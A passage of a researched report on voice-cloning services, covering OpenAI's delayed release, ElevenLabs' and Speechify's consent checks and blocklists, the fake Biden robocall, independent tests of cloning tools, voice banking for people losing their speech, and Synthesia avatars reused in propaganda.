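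Fraud kept growing in 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI withheld voice copying for almost all of that period. Goldstein and Sattar say synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, and voice fraud in banking rose by roughly another 30% in 2025. Both work for a fraud intelligence company and don't explain how anyone counted the attacks, so the exact figures deserve some caution. If the figures are even roughly right, criminals had little trouble finding other tools. An unrestricted release by OpenAI might have made fraud worse still, but the company does not seem to have planned one.

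The delay more plausibly gave OpenAI itself time to develop a consent check. In March 2024 it was still proposing to check whether speakers had agreed, and by late 2026 it required a recording of the speaker's consent and a check that the voices matched. OpenAI probably did not need 20 months for this, because Microsoft had been using a similar check since 2021.

### Restraint or gesture

OpenAI presented the delay as responsible restraint. It said that imitating people's voices carried serious risks, which were "especially top of mind in an election year", and that it would decide on wider release after hearing from others and studying the small tests. BGR accepted this explanation, as did Speech Technology's *OpenAI Holds Off on Voice Cloning Tech for Now*, which reported that the company had been ready to release the model and pulled back as fears of misuse grew. The postponed launch supports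 this reading, since OpenAI had already set prices and gave up some revenue by waiting.

The less flattering interpretation is that holding back was mostly a gesture that made OpenAI look careful and its technology look powerful, while customers bought the same ability elsewhere. The Associated Press reported the main facts behind this interpretation without endorsing it. It pointed to the start-ups and noted that OpenAI had applied to trademark the name Voice Engine ten days before the announcement, which suggested commercial plans. TechCrunch's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025) said that concern about misuse and a wish to avoid regulatory scrutiny probably both played a part.

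Altman later made an argument that supports the sceptics. In July 2025, while warning about AI that could defeat authentication, he predicted that "some bad actor is going to release it" and added that doing so was not very difficult, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'*. If he was right, one company's refusal to sell could not have protected the banks for long.

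The two readings are largely compatible. OpenAI may have sincerely wanted to avoid contributing to fraud and still have had almost no effect on the amount of fraud. The timing of the release counts against the stronger claim that OpenAI was waiting for society to adapt. Custom Voices arrived in December 2025, less than five months after Altman's complaint about voiceprints, when banks were still using them. In the announcement, Salama mentioned none of the four goals and justified the release on the grounds that OpenAI would limit it to eligible customers, which had also been the plan in March 2024.

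## ElevenLabs and other services open to anyone

Unlike Microsoft and OpenAI, which chose their customers, the start-up ElevenLabs opened its voice-copying software to the public in January 2023. At first, people could use it for free without giving a name. The company had developed the technology to dub films, audiobooks and games into other languages while keeping the speaker's voice and emotion.

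Within days, users of the message board 4chan were making fake recordings of celebrities, as The Verge reported in *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) describes clips in which Emma Watson appeared to read from *Mein Kampf* and Bill Gates appeared to say that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS.

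After what it called a "crazy weekend", ElevenLabs announced its first safeguards by 1 February. According to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023), the company stopped free users from creating custom voices, said it would ban accounts reported for harmful content, and planned a tool to detect AI-generated audio.

Asking for payment details works as a light identity check, because a card can usually be traced to someone, but it does not establish that the copied person has agreed. The price deters few people. A clone cost $5 in March 2025, and Fora Soft (2026), a software company, gives prices from $6 a month for instant clones and $22 for professional ones as of November 2026.

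### Two kinds of clone, two kinds of proof

An instant clone at ElevenLabs needs only a minute or two of audio and is ready in seconds. A professional clone needs at least 30 minutes of clean recordings and, by most of the company's estimates, takes several hours to train.

For a long time, ElevenLabs also required different proof for instant and professional clones. Users making an instant clone only had to confirm that they had the right to use the voice, while those making a professional clone had to pass a live check, called Voice Captcha, by reading a prompt aloud within ten seconds. ElevenLabs said the check was stricter for professional clones because of their high fidelity.

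The rule for professional clones went beyond consent. According to the help pages in ElevenLabs' *Voice Cloning*, customers can make one only of their own voice, even if someone else agrees to be copied. This spares the company from judging whether a permission is genuine. It only has to establish that the person at the microphone is the person in the recordings, which a speaker match can do fairly well. But the daughter can't make a professional clone for her father from her own account, however willing he is. (ElevenLabs runs a separate programme for patients losing their speech.)

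An instant clone is probably good enough for a scam call, which weakens the argument that higher fidelity justified a stricter check. A fraudster will also rarely find half an hour of clean speech by a private person, so the stricter check applied to the product that was harder to use against ordinary families. It made more sense as protection for politicians and celebrities, who have hours of clean speech online.

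Alania-2, the Turkish service described earlier, still had the same split in November 2026, but measurements by Saygili and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of clone differ only modestly in risk. The service's consent check treats two recordings as the same speaker if their similarity is at least 0.45, and instant clones averaged about 0.65. If both figures come from the same kind of measurement, as seems likely, the average instant clone scores well above the service's threshold for a match.

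The evidence for the live check itself is also thin. Saygili and colleagues tested it on 13 speakers and reported that it accepted 0.45% of 2,460 mismatched pairs, or about 11. They also reported that it wrongly rejected 0.5% of genuine pairs, but they tested only 84, and a single rejection would be 1.2%. The reported rate must be some kind of estimate that falls between possible results, and a larger trial could easily give a different figure.

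During 2026, ElevenLabs seems to have stopped applying different verification rules to its two kinds of voice clone. In April, its *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* still described Voice Captcha as a requirement for professional clones. By November, its documentation, *Voice cloning*, listed a verification step for both kinds. The user reads a newly generated script, and software compares this live recording with the uploaded sample.

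The company accepts that verification "cannot guarantee that the provided recording truly belongs to the requester", and it leaves responsibility for authorised use with the customer. Still, the new rule should stop a fraudster who has only a clip of someone's voice and is willing to tick a consent box. It will also stop some honest users. An audio producer with written permission from a narrator now needs the narrator at a microphone, even for an instant clone.

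### Blocked voices, monitoring and tracing

ElevenLabs also screens uploaded samples against a list of protected voices, called No-Go Voices, which is similar to the no-go list that OpenAI proposed in 2024. In March 2025 the list covered hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes the list as covering officials, political candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people. The company adds names in response to user reports, current events and new election cycles.

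Lying about permission can get a user past a consent check, but not past a list like this. However, someone has to decide in advance whose voices the list should protect.

After a user makes a clone, ElevenLabs relies on monitoring. Automated systems scan for scams, hate speech and sexual abuse of children. They can block some material before the service generates it and sort other material for human review. The company can also trace a recording to the account that made it. Since 2023 it has offered the public a free tool for checking whether a clip came from ElevenLabs, and it recently began adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark.

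ElevenLabs presents these measures as overlapping layers, so that if someone evades one, others remain. But the measures serve different purposes, and tracing can help only after the harm is done, if somebody notices the recording and reports it.

### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

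The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the American communications regulator, describes how the call was made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's signature word. He emailed the script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on Saturday morning, and the acquaintance made the audio with ElevenLabs and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, a company called Voice Broadcasting had started 9,581 calls, which displayed a phone number belonging to the household of a former state Democratic Party chair.

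The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans. According to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*, he said that the recordings took about 20 minutes and that he thought Biden's campaign had authorised the work. If that is true, attestation failed in an unusual way, because Carpenter may have believed the statement he was making and the person who planned the robocalls never had to make one. A live speaker match would have stopped Carpenter at ElevenLabs whatever he believed, since Biden was not there to read the prompt.

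Investigators then followed two leads, one of which was the audio itself. Pindrop, a voice-security company, analysed it and identified ElevenLabs' software as the source. ElevenLabs suspended the account of the person who made the audio within a week of the calls, according to an unnamed source in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). ElevenLabs would not comment on the case.

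An industry group that traces illegal calls also tracked these calls through the phone network, and found that a number of them had entered it through Lingo Telecom. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation. Life Corporation then named Voice Broadcasting, which had made the calls for Kramer.

The account record led to Carpenter, and the phone records led to Kramer. The FCC supported its finding about ElevenLabs with Pindrop's analysis and a news report, and cited no records from ElevenLabs. Tracing an account can identify whoever made a recording, and it let the company cut off that user quickly. But finding the organiser depended mostly on the phone companies, whose duty to help trace calls is unrelated to voice cloning. A fraudster who played a cloned voice from a prepaid phone would be much harder to trace through phone records.

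The penalties show a similar gap. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false caller number with intent to cause harm, which would have been illegal with a human voice too. Lingo settled for $1 million. In a civil case, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting signed a consent judgment, published by the League of Women Voters (2025), acknowledging that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". Kramer never appeared in that case. According to the League, the court entered a default judgment against him, awarded damages to three voters, and permanently barred him from running such campaigns nationwide.

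Kramer admitted organising the call and said he had wanted to warn people about AI, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 charges of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). His lawyers had argued that the primary was an unsanctioned straw poll, and that Biden was neither named in the message nor a declared candidate. Kramer told Ramer that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

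Everyone therefore knew who was responsible, but punishing him through the legal system was still hard. None of these cases was against ElevenLabs. The FCC did address the technology more generally by confirming, within three weeks of the calls, that existing restrictions on calls with artificial voices covered AI-generated voices.

### Testing with politicians' voices

Four months after the Biden call, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether popular tools would produce similar recordings. Its *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) covers the six publicly accessible tools with the most web traffic. Researchers took one public video of each of eight American, British and European Union politicians and tried to make every tool produce five false statements in each voice, for a total of 240 attempts. The statements included a warning to stay away from the polls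 because of bomb threats and an admission of election fraud.

| Tool | What it required | Convincing fakes | Blocked | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | Voice sample | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | Voice sample | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | Set statement in the voice | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | Set statement in the voice | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | Set statement in the voice | 27 | 0 | 13 |
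| ElevenLabs | Voice sample, screened against a list | 14 | 25 | 1 |

The tools produced convincing fakes in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80%. The researchers judged which fakes were convincing, and their group was campaigning for regulation, so a stricter judge might have reached a lower figure. The attempts also weren't fully independent. A tool that accepts a politician's voice will usually read all five statements, so the test was closer to 48 trials, one for each pairing of a tool with a politician. But the tools refused only 25 attempts, and that count doesn't depend on a judgment of how convincing the fakes were.

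All 25 blocked statements were at ElevenLabs, whose list of screened voices included Biden by then. The company blocked every statement in the voices of the five American and British politicians. It blocked none in the voices of the president of France and two senior European Union officials, and 14 of those 15 recordings were convincing. The screening evidently worked well on the voices it covered, but the company had left these three off its list a month before European elections.

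Requiring a set statement helped much less. The three tools that did so produced convincing fakes in 99 of 120 attempts (82.5%), compared with all 80 attempts at the two tools that required only a sample. None of the three refused any attempt in the final count, and the requirement's only measurable effect was to make some clips sound worse.

Most of the companies had policies against cloning people without consent or creating misleading content, and ElevenLabs and Veed specifically prohibited content meant to influence elections. Invideo AI made the problem worse by expanding prompts by default. When researchers entered a short bomb-threat warning for Biden's voice, the tool wrote and voiced a one-minute speech, adding that the election was "only delayed, not denied".

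### Testing with a private person's voice

The March 2025 Consumer Reports test described earlier was smaller but closer to the father's situation, because the employee whose voice the investigators copied would not be on any list of famous voices. Four of the six companies relied on attestation alone.

ElevenLabs had done best with politicians but was one of those four. In its response, it accurately listed Voice Captcha and No-Go Voices among its existing safeguards. But Voice Captcha applied to professional clones, and No-Go Voices did not protect an employee who wasn't well known.

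Resemble AI and Descript had stronger checks. Resemble AI required a live recording, but Consumer Reports easily got past it. Consumer Reports was also unimpressed by Descript's consent statement, but the NBC News report carried by NBC Miami called it "somewhat effective" and the best of the six. A Resemble AI spokesperson told NBC News that the company had "implemented robust safeguards".

The investigators also found that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account, as Claburn reported for The Register, and that all four let users make a clone for free. ElevenLabs at least had a payment record, but anyone can invent a name and an email address. If a cloned voice from one of the other four services had turned up in a fraud, the company might have traced it to an account and learned very little about who was behind it.

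With one employee's voice and six companies, the test can't show how often these checks fail.

### What changed afterwards

ElevenLabs' main change was to add a verification step for instant clones, which in principle closed the gap Consumer Reports had found. Both outside tests came before this change, so they don't show how well it works. The company has also helped others detect its output. By March 2025 it had given Reality Defender, a detection company, more than 295 hours of synthetic speech, about a fifth of the material Reality Defender used to train its detectors.

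Speechify changed later and more abruptly. In July 2026, sixteen months after the Consumer Reports test, UCLA law students tested its consumer products for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). They cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure and used them to read known scam scripts, including a grandchild's plea for $5,000 bail. They also used a clone of Biden's voice to recreate the New Hampshire message, two and a half years after the original. According to the complaint, Speechify's checks offered no meaningful protection and the company did not moderate the scripts.

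On 13 August, seventeen days after the complaint, Speechify announced that its developer API would require the spoken consent check described earlier. Speechify normally gives developers 12 months to adapt to such a change, but it allowed about six weeks for this one, saying that cloning a voice without checking consent was "a safety liability". The complaint may have hastened the decision, though the company had probably started building the check before then.

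Speechify has since changed its API to refuse cloning requests from some jurisdictions and to let developers attach an identifier to each of their users, so that Speechify can block one abuser without cutting off a whole app. It also gives the public a way to check for its watermark, as a California law requires. Speechify limits cloning through the API to paid plans, according to its *Voice cloning consent*. But in the same period, it stopped restricting cloning on one of its newer models to a list of approved customers, which widened access even as the company required stricter proof of consent.

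These changes apply to the API, but the students tested Speechify's app and web studio. It is unclear whether the studio now makes the same check. There appears to be no comparable public record of what Descript, Resemble AI, PlayHT and Lovo changed after the test.

### The argument over friction

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep these services easy to use. Most people who copy a voice are presumably making narration, translations or something similar, and each extra step slows them down. ElevenLabs recommends instant clones for trying out ideas and for speakers who cannot manage long recording sessions. A live check also blocks customers who have permission from a speaker who isn't present. And if one company has strict rules, fraudsters may merely switch to another company or to a model that anyone can download.

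Easy access is also good for business. ElevenLabs announced $80 million in new investment, at a valuation of $1.1 billion, the same week it suspended the account behind the Biden audio.

Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, told Claburn that freely available software complicates matters, but that it is still worth pressing American companies to do better. The Biden call supports her to some extent. Carpenter did a quick job for $150 with a convenient website, and people like him may not bother to install and run a model themselves, though a determined criminal group would.

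Critics also argue that the law already requires more. The Federal Trade Commission considers a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Voice cloning fits the second condition unusually well, because a person whose voice is copied by a stranger isn't the company's customer and can't avoid the harm by choosing a company with better safeguards. The Consumer Federation of America also alleges deception, arguing that a safeguard that barely works leads people to believe they are protected. In a separate campaign, Consumer Reports asked the commission to hold companies responsible when their cloning products enable scams (*More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*).

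The companies' point about substitutes is strongest when only one of them tightens its rules. In May 2024, someone whom ElevenLabs refused a copy of Biden's voice could have tried five other popular websites, none of which consistently blocked it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate concluded that safety standards should be binding across the industry, because otherwise careful companies lose customers to less careful ones. A common standard would make switching websites less useful to a fraudster, though it could not remove the models that people have already downloaded.

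## Voice banking for people who are losing their speech

ElevenLabs and Speechify now ask for a live reading before cloning a voice. That rule works badly for people who are losing or have lost their speech, even though they are among those with the strongest reasons to want a copy.

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which doctors in Britain usually call motor neurone disease (MND), destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. As the tongue, lips, vocal cords and chest weaken, speech becomes faint or slurred, according to the MND Association's *Voice banking and message banking* (2026). In about a quarter of patients, the disease affects speech and swallowing first. *Communication Support for People with ALS* cites a Nebraska database in which about 95% of patients became unable to speak before they died. Many patients live only two or three years after their first symptoms.

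Other conditions leave less time for recording. A patient who needs surgery for tongue cancer may have only hours or days to record, and a stroke comes without warning.

People who cannot speak can type messages, using their eyes if necessary, and have a device read the messages aloud. The standard voices on these devices are clear, but they sound like somebody else. Cave and Bloch (2020), in *Voice banking in MND*, quote a man who wanted people to know it was him, "as opposed to being like a SatNav".

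### Banking a voice, banking messages and rebuilding

Voice banking means recording a set of sentences in advance so that software can build a synthetic voice that can say anything the owner types. Message banking stores whole phrases and plays them back as the person said them. The MND Association recommends message banking where tone matters, such as when laughing, calling a pet or saying "I love you". In *Voice banking*, the UK's Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists (RCSLT) advises discussing the two methods together because many people use both.

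The association also suggests recording a bedtime story. That would give the dying father in the earlier example much of what his daughter wants, without a voice clone. But he would have to choose the books while he could still read aloud, and his grandchildren could not hear him read any others.

People who did not bank their voice in time may be able to rebuild it from old recordings. The Scottish company CereProc did this in 2010 for the film critic Roger Ebert, who had lost his speech to throat cancer. *Making my voice and owning its future* points out that Ebert's case was special because his job had left hours of broadcast-quality recordings. Most people had nothing comparable, so for years rebuilding was an option mainly for broadcasters.

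### How the work shrank

Voice banking used to take a long time, even though the people doing it had little time or energy. *Voice Banking for Individuals living with MND* (Judge and Hayton, 2022) describes a health service in Sheffield whose patients had to record 1,600 sentences for the ModelTalker system. The service lent them a laptop and headset, and an assistant could visit up to six times to help. Half of those who finished took more than 13 weeks, and one took 65.

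Other suppliers needed less recorded speech. Acapela needed 350 phrases in 2019, and a Boston clinic working with the company VocaliD needed two to three hours of speech, according to HealthExec's *AI helps bring voices to the voiceless*. British and Irish charities later promoted an e-book that people can read aloud to bank their voice in under half an hour. One of its backers, quoted in the Irish Motor Neurone Disease Association's *New developments in Voice Banking for those with MND*, said the older process had often been "very lonely".

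Apple originally asked users of Personal Voice, a feature built into its phones and computers, to read prompts for 15 minutes. With iOS 26, users read ten phrases and the phone builds the voice in less than a minute, 9to5Mac reports.

Rebuilding a lost voice has changed even more. A teaser on the page for ElevenLabs' *Expanding access* describes Sarah Ezekiel, who regained her voice from eight seconds of audio on an old VHS tape and could finally let her children hear it.

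For some patients, rebuilding the voice they had before their illness matters more than speed. Ian Barry, an Australian television director, had been slurring his words for years when his speech pathologist first raised voice banking in 2024. *Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025) describes how he recorded 50 phrases and got back a synthetic voice as slow and blurred as his own speech, which he found painful to listen to. A year later, ElevenLabs' software produced a fluent voice from a short clip of an interview he had given before the illness. He used that voice to deliver an eight-minute statement to a parliamentary inquiry, and noticed that the minister listened and took notes instead of interrupting.

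### What the clinical studies found

Most people with these illnesses never bank a voice, often because nobody has told them about it. Judge and Hayton reviewed the records of all 62 people with MND treated by Sheffield's neurological services in 2018 and 2019. Thirty-six did not mention voice banking, even though the city had a dedicated service. The result disappointed the researchers, although therapists may have discussed voice banking with some patients without noting it.

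Sixteen of the 62 started banking and 15 finished. Six were using the voice on a device by the time of the review, and the other nine could still speak well enough not to need it. Seven people had declined. Seven of the 15 who finished returned a questionnaire, and all seven said they would do it again. Their views of the voice were more mixed, and one called it "a bit electronic". People who had declined did not get the questionnaire, so it shows little about how burdensome the process seemed to them.

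A much larger study found a similar lack of awareness. The International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations (2024) surveyed more than 1,900 patients, caregivers and others in 54 countries during 2023. Over half had never heard of preserving a voice, almost 10% had done so, and slightly more planned to. Awareness was lower in poorer and non-English-speaking countries. The alliance recruited people through its member charities and social media, so patients with no link to a charity probably know even less.

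Cave and Bloch interviewed 12 people with MND in England and nine relatives to learn why people do or don't bank their voices. Nine of the 12 had chosen to. Those who banked mostly wanted to preserve part of who they were, and some saw it as a way of fighting back against the disease.

The three who refused gave different reasons. One woman wanted neither a synthetic voice nor a copy of her changed speech. Another, who could still speak normally, did not want to think about losing her speech yet and preferred to make videos for her family. A man doubted that the effort was worth it for the time he had left. Newer tools largely address the man's objection, and rebuilding the voice addresses part of the first woman's. Neither helps someone who is not ready to think about losing their speech, and waiting is risky because the best time to record is before speech changes.

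The study is limited because people who had refused were hard to find and Cave himself ran the MND Association's voice banking project. But the complaints about professional support are specific. One patient had to decide which therapist to believe when staff at the same hospital disagreed about whether banking was worthwhile for her. Others found the software too hard to use alone. Even with help from trained volunteers, about 100 people who banked their voices in 2018 took an average of three months.

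Cancer surgery requires a much faster process. In *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026) recorded 34 patients at a hospital in Bengaluru before operations to remove part or all of the tongue. Each patient talked into a phone for about 30 to 60 seconds. The team had to discard eight recordings, nearly a quarter, as unsuitable. For the other 26, a freely available model made a clone from 10 to 12 seconds of speech in about half an hour, on a computer without a graphics processor.

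After surgery, the patients listened to their cloned voices and rated them from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.5 for whether the voice was recognisably theirs. For emotional acceptance, which covers comfort and distress, the patients' individual scores average about 2.5, and two of the 26 rated it above the midpoint. Their ratings for wanting to use the voice and recommending it averaged 3.5. So a patient may recognise a voice as their own and still find it upsetting to hear, perhaps especially soon after losing the original. Relatives were generally somewhat more positive.

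Dange and colleagues did not test whether the voices helped anyone communicate, and such evidence is lacking across the field. Cave and Bloch found no earlier study comparing life with a banked voice and life with a standard one, and researchers did not register an Australian study of how people use banked voices until August 2024 (ANZCTR's *Investigating Acceptability and Usage of Voice Banking* (2024)). The case for a benefit rests mainly on accounts from patients and families. These are often persuasive, but most come from people who chose to go through with voice banking.

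### Apple's gate and ElevenLabs' gate

Apple and ElevenLabs both serve people who are losing their speech, but they control access in almost opposite ways.

Apple describes Personal Voice as a feature for users at risk of losing their speech, but it doesn't ask users about illness, and 9to5Mac recommends the feature to iPhone owners in general. The user reads aloud phrases shown on the screen, and the device builds the voice from those recordings. The Live Speech function then reads typed text in that voice, including during phone calls. Apple says the processing happens on the device to keep the user's information private.

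This is a kind of live capture in which the phrases read aloud also serve as the voice sample. A fraudster who has a clip of the father cannot upload it. If the fraudster read the phrases himself, he would get a copy of his own voice, and he would already need a clone of the father's voice to play the phone a fake reading. A relative could still pressure or trick the father into reading ten phrases, and because the voice stays on the device, Apple presumably cannot see what anyone does with it afterwards.

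ElevenLabs' Impact Program bases eligibility on a patient's diagnosis. According to ElevenLabs, the patient opens a free account, with no card details required, and applies through the charity that covers their region and condition. Approved patients get a free five-year licence, which the company can extend, and clinicians can get a one-year licence to help their patients. ElevenLabs' *On track to help 1 million people regain their voice* refers to "verified" patients with multiple system atrophy, a disease that damages speech, and describes a free plan for people in Britain with cancers of the mouth, head or neck.

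| | Apple Personal Voice | ElevenLabs Impact Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Anyone with a suitable device | Patients with permanent speech loss, people about to lose their speech, and clinicians |
| Main check | The user reads prompted phrases | A partner charity confirms eligibility |
| Can it use old recordings? | No | Yes |
| Where the voice is made | On the user's device | On ElevenLabs' service |
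| Who is shut out | People whose speech has already gone or changed badly | Patients whose region or illness no charity covers |

Apple's approach therefore suits someone with a recent diagnosis who can still speak clearly. It would have given Barry another copy of his slurred speech, and Ezekiel could not have used it.

ElevenLabs wants to give free voices to one million people and values this commitment at $1 billion, or $1,000 per person. Over a five-year licence, that is about $17 a month, which suggests the company is counting what it would normally charge. Its costs are probably lower.

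It is hard to tell how close the programme has come to its goal. It began in August 2024 and was working with 50 non-profit organisations by the end of that year, according to a summary in Plushcap's *ElevenLabs Impact Program 2024*. In late November 2026, ElevenLabs put the number at more than 2,500, but its programme page didn't say how many people had received a voice. The number of organisations is a poor substitute because the programme also supports education and culture, with recent partners including a martial arts club in Mauritius and the makers of an audio tour of a covered bridge.

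Judge and Hayton cite a worldwide ALS rate of about 1.59 new cases per 100,000 people a year, or roughly 130,000 people. Even if every one of them signed up, the company would need nearly eight years to reach its target of a million users. It will also have to reach many people with cancer, cerebral palsy and other conditions, and find organisations able to vouch for them.

### When the patient cannot read the statement

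OpenAI's hospital pilot, one of the early Voice Engine tests, came close to the hardest case. Alexis Bogan's speech was badly damaged after surgeons removed a tumour from the back of her brain. After months of rehabilitation she could talk, but people could hear her only in a quiet room, according to Government Technology's *Can AI give someone back their voice when they lose it?*. She agreed to take part at 21, and for the sample she found a recipe demonstration she had filmed for a school project at 15.

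Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had approached Bogan's doctors while looking for medical uses. The doctors worked with the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island, and they, not Bogan, put the recording into the model. This fitted OpenAI's rule at the time that partners could not let individuals create their own voices. It also meant that people who knew Bogan could see that she had agreed and that she was the girl in the video.

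She would probably have had trouble with the consent check OpenAI now uses. She would have had to read a fixed sentence without a mistake, and the software would then have compared her damaged adult voice with a recording of herself as a healthy teenager.

ElevenLabs' newer rule for instant clones raises the same difficulty. Barry cloned his voice in 2025, when instant clones required only the user's word. If he had to read a script aloud today and match his voice in the old interview, he might well fail. ElevenLabs does not explain in its published steps for patients what happens to an applicant who cannot give a live reading.

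The hardest case is someone who cannot speak at all and whose only recordings are home videos. Such a person can often still make decisions and give consent by typing with their eyes, signing a form or nodding in front of a witness. In their own research, Cave and Bloch let people whose hands were too weak to sign a consent form agree on an audio recording instead. A voice company could do the reverse and accept a signature or a typed statement from someone who cannot record one.

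It would then need to check separately that the voice in the video belongs to the patient. A home video is more useful than a bare audio clip because it usually shows who is talking. A clinician or charity worker could compare the face with the person in front of them and ask a relative to confirm it. This takes staff time, and someone could fake the video, but they would also need a fake patient, which is a lot of work to clone one voice.

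Some patients use a donor's voice instead. The MND Association suggests asking a friend or relative with a similar accent, and talking it over with the family first, since they may have feelings about it. Consent is simpler because the donor can speak and pass an ordinary check.

Some people with ALS also develop dementia and may lose the capacity to consent to a voice clone. The published studies offer little guidance on these patients, and Cave and Bloch excluded anyone whose capacity to consent was in doubt. A relative might ask for a clone on such a patient's behalf, but the usual medical justification is that the patient will decide what the voice says. If the patient can no longer do that, someone else will be speaking in their voice. That might comfort the family, but it goes beyond restoring the patient's speech, and a company would have good reason to ask for instructions the patient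 left while still able to decide.

### After the patient dies

Banked messages cause few problems after a death. They contain only what the person chose to say, and the ALS Association (2024) tells families they can download the recordings and keep them forever.

People can keep using a synthetic voice to produce new speech. The actor Eric Dane, who had ALS, received a voice from ElevenLabs. In *ElevenLabs debuts ’11 Voices’ docuseries at SXSW as part of global campaign*, a company press release carried by KBEW 98 Country, the mother of his daughters said it had moved him to know that they "would always be able to hear his voice". That suggests he was happy for them to have it, but leaves open whether they could use it to read a letter he never wrote or license it to a film company.

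The programmes have left much of this open. Patients in the Bengaluru study gave written consent to recording, cloning, research use and clinical communication, and could withdraw permission for future use. But the hospital kept the cloned voices on its own computer, and Dange and colleagues acknowledge that it had not yet set formal rules for storing, sharing or deleting them. Patients also cannot withdraw permission after they die. ElevenLabs' licence lasts five years at a time, but the company does not explain in its application steps who controls the voice if the patient dies before the licence ends. With Apple's system, control may in practice pass to whoever can unlock the phone.

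A developer could deal with most of this by asking patients at sign-up who may use their voice after their death, for what, and when to delete it. These questions are unpleasant to put to someone who has just received a diagnosis. El-Wahsh, Barry's speech pathologist, admits that early in her career she was nervous about raising voice banking at all. But nobody else can answer the questions with the same authority, and the patient may not be able to answer them later.

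### Is medical need a good credential?

A diagnosis is much stronger evidence of good intentions than a stated purpose, because other people can confirm it. A clinician may have treated the patient for months, and a charity may know the family. A fraudster would have to fake an illness and deal with people who meet real patients every week, when he could buy voice cloning elsewhere for a few dollars or download it for free.

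A diagnosis shows who needs a voice, but not whose voice is in the recording. A genuine patient, or a son who manages the account, could upload a clip of a neighbour, and ElevenLabs' list of protected voices would not cover that neighbour. A charity that also asked someone to confirm whose voice was recorded would close most of this gap.

Requiring patients to apply through charities also excludes some patients with a legitimate need. ElevenLabs invites organisations to come forward for regions and diagnoses it does not yet cover, so some patients currently have nobody to apply through. Many more never apply because they have not heard of the technology or are referred too late.

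No published fraud case appears to involve a voice from Personal Voice, the Impact Program or the hospital pilot. That is encouraging but, as with Microsoft's approved voices, only weak evidence that the checks work. Barry argues that people should not withhold helpful technologies "out of fear of potential misuse", though he accepts that safeguards must develop alongside them. His argument is persuasive for these patients, because each of them benefits greatly and refusing them would hardly hinder criminals.

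The more realistic danger is to the patients. In Bengaluru, the clones' computer-measured similarity scores were generally within the range for different parts of the patient's own recording, so a bank's voice check may well accept a clone. Anyone with access to the patient's device or account, including a dishonest carer, could use the clone.

Cave and Bloch interviewed a man whose bank recognised him by his voice when he called. He worried that someone could misuse his synthetic voice, so he turned off voice access to his account, but he still banked his voice.

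## Synthesia's consenting actors and business-only rules

Actors license their faces to Synthesia, a London company founded in 2017, for use as avatars. A customer picks an avatar and types a script, and the software makes a video of the avatar reading it aloud. The actors therefore leave what their copies say to customers, whereas patients who bank their voices usually decide this themselves. Most customers make training films and other business videos.

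Every customer can use stock avatars, most of which copy paid actors. A custom avatar copies a particular person on the customer's side, such as an employee who presents the company's training.

Synthesia combined consent checks with content screening. It told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that nobody could recreate a person on its platform without that person's "explicit recorded consent", and that software and human moderators screened all content before customers received it. This evidence appears to date from 2022. By July 2024 the company was checking that the person filmed for an avatar was who the customer claimed, according to GZERO Media (2024).

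The rules were strictest for stock avatars, because an actor might not want to be associated with what a customer wrote. Customers could not use these avatars for content about politics, religion, race, gender, sexuality, tobacco or gambling, or have them describe first-person experiences. Synthesia planned to check customers' identities but was not yet doing so.

Synthesia's stated checks were much more extensive than those ElevenLabs had at its launch, but Synthesia's stock avatars still appeared in three propaganda campaigns within a few months.

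### Three propaganda campaigns

The first served a pro-China spam network called Spamouflage. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* describes two videos from late 2022 in which a male and a female newsreader presented for an invented outlet, Wolf News. One video criticised the American government over gun violence and the other called for cooperation between China and the United States. Graphika, which investigates online influence campaigns, at first assumed the network had hired actors. Its investigators then used a reverse image search and found the same faces in unrelated advertisements and in Synthesia's catalogue, under the names Anna and Jason. None of the Wolf News videos they found had more than 300 views.

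In January 2023, videos supporting Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, circulated on WhatsApp. Several avatars read the same script, including one who introduced herself as Alisha, a pan-Africanist, and asked people to support "the authorities of the transition". VICE's *Someone Made AI Videos of ‘Americans’ Backing a Military Coup in West Africa* (2023) noted that one of these avatars also appeared in a promotional video on Synthesia's YouTube channel, where it said the company's moderators made it "impossible to spread misinformation". Synthesia banned the user who made the Burkina Faso videos but would not say who it was.

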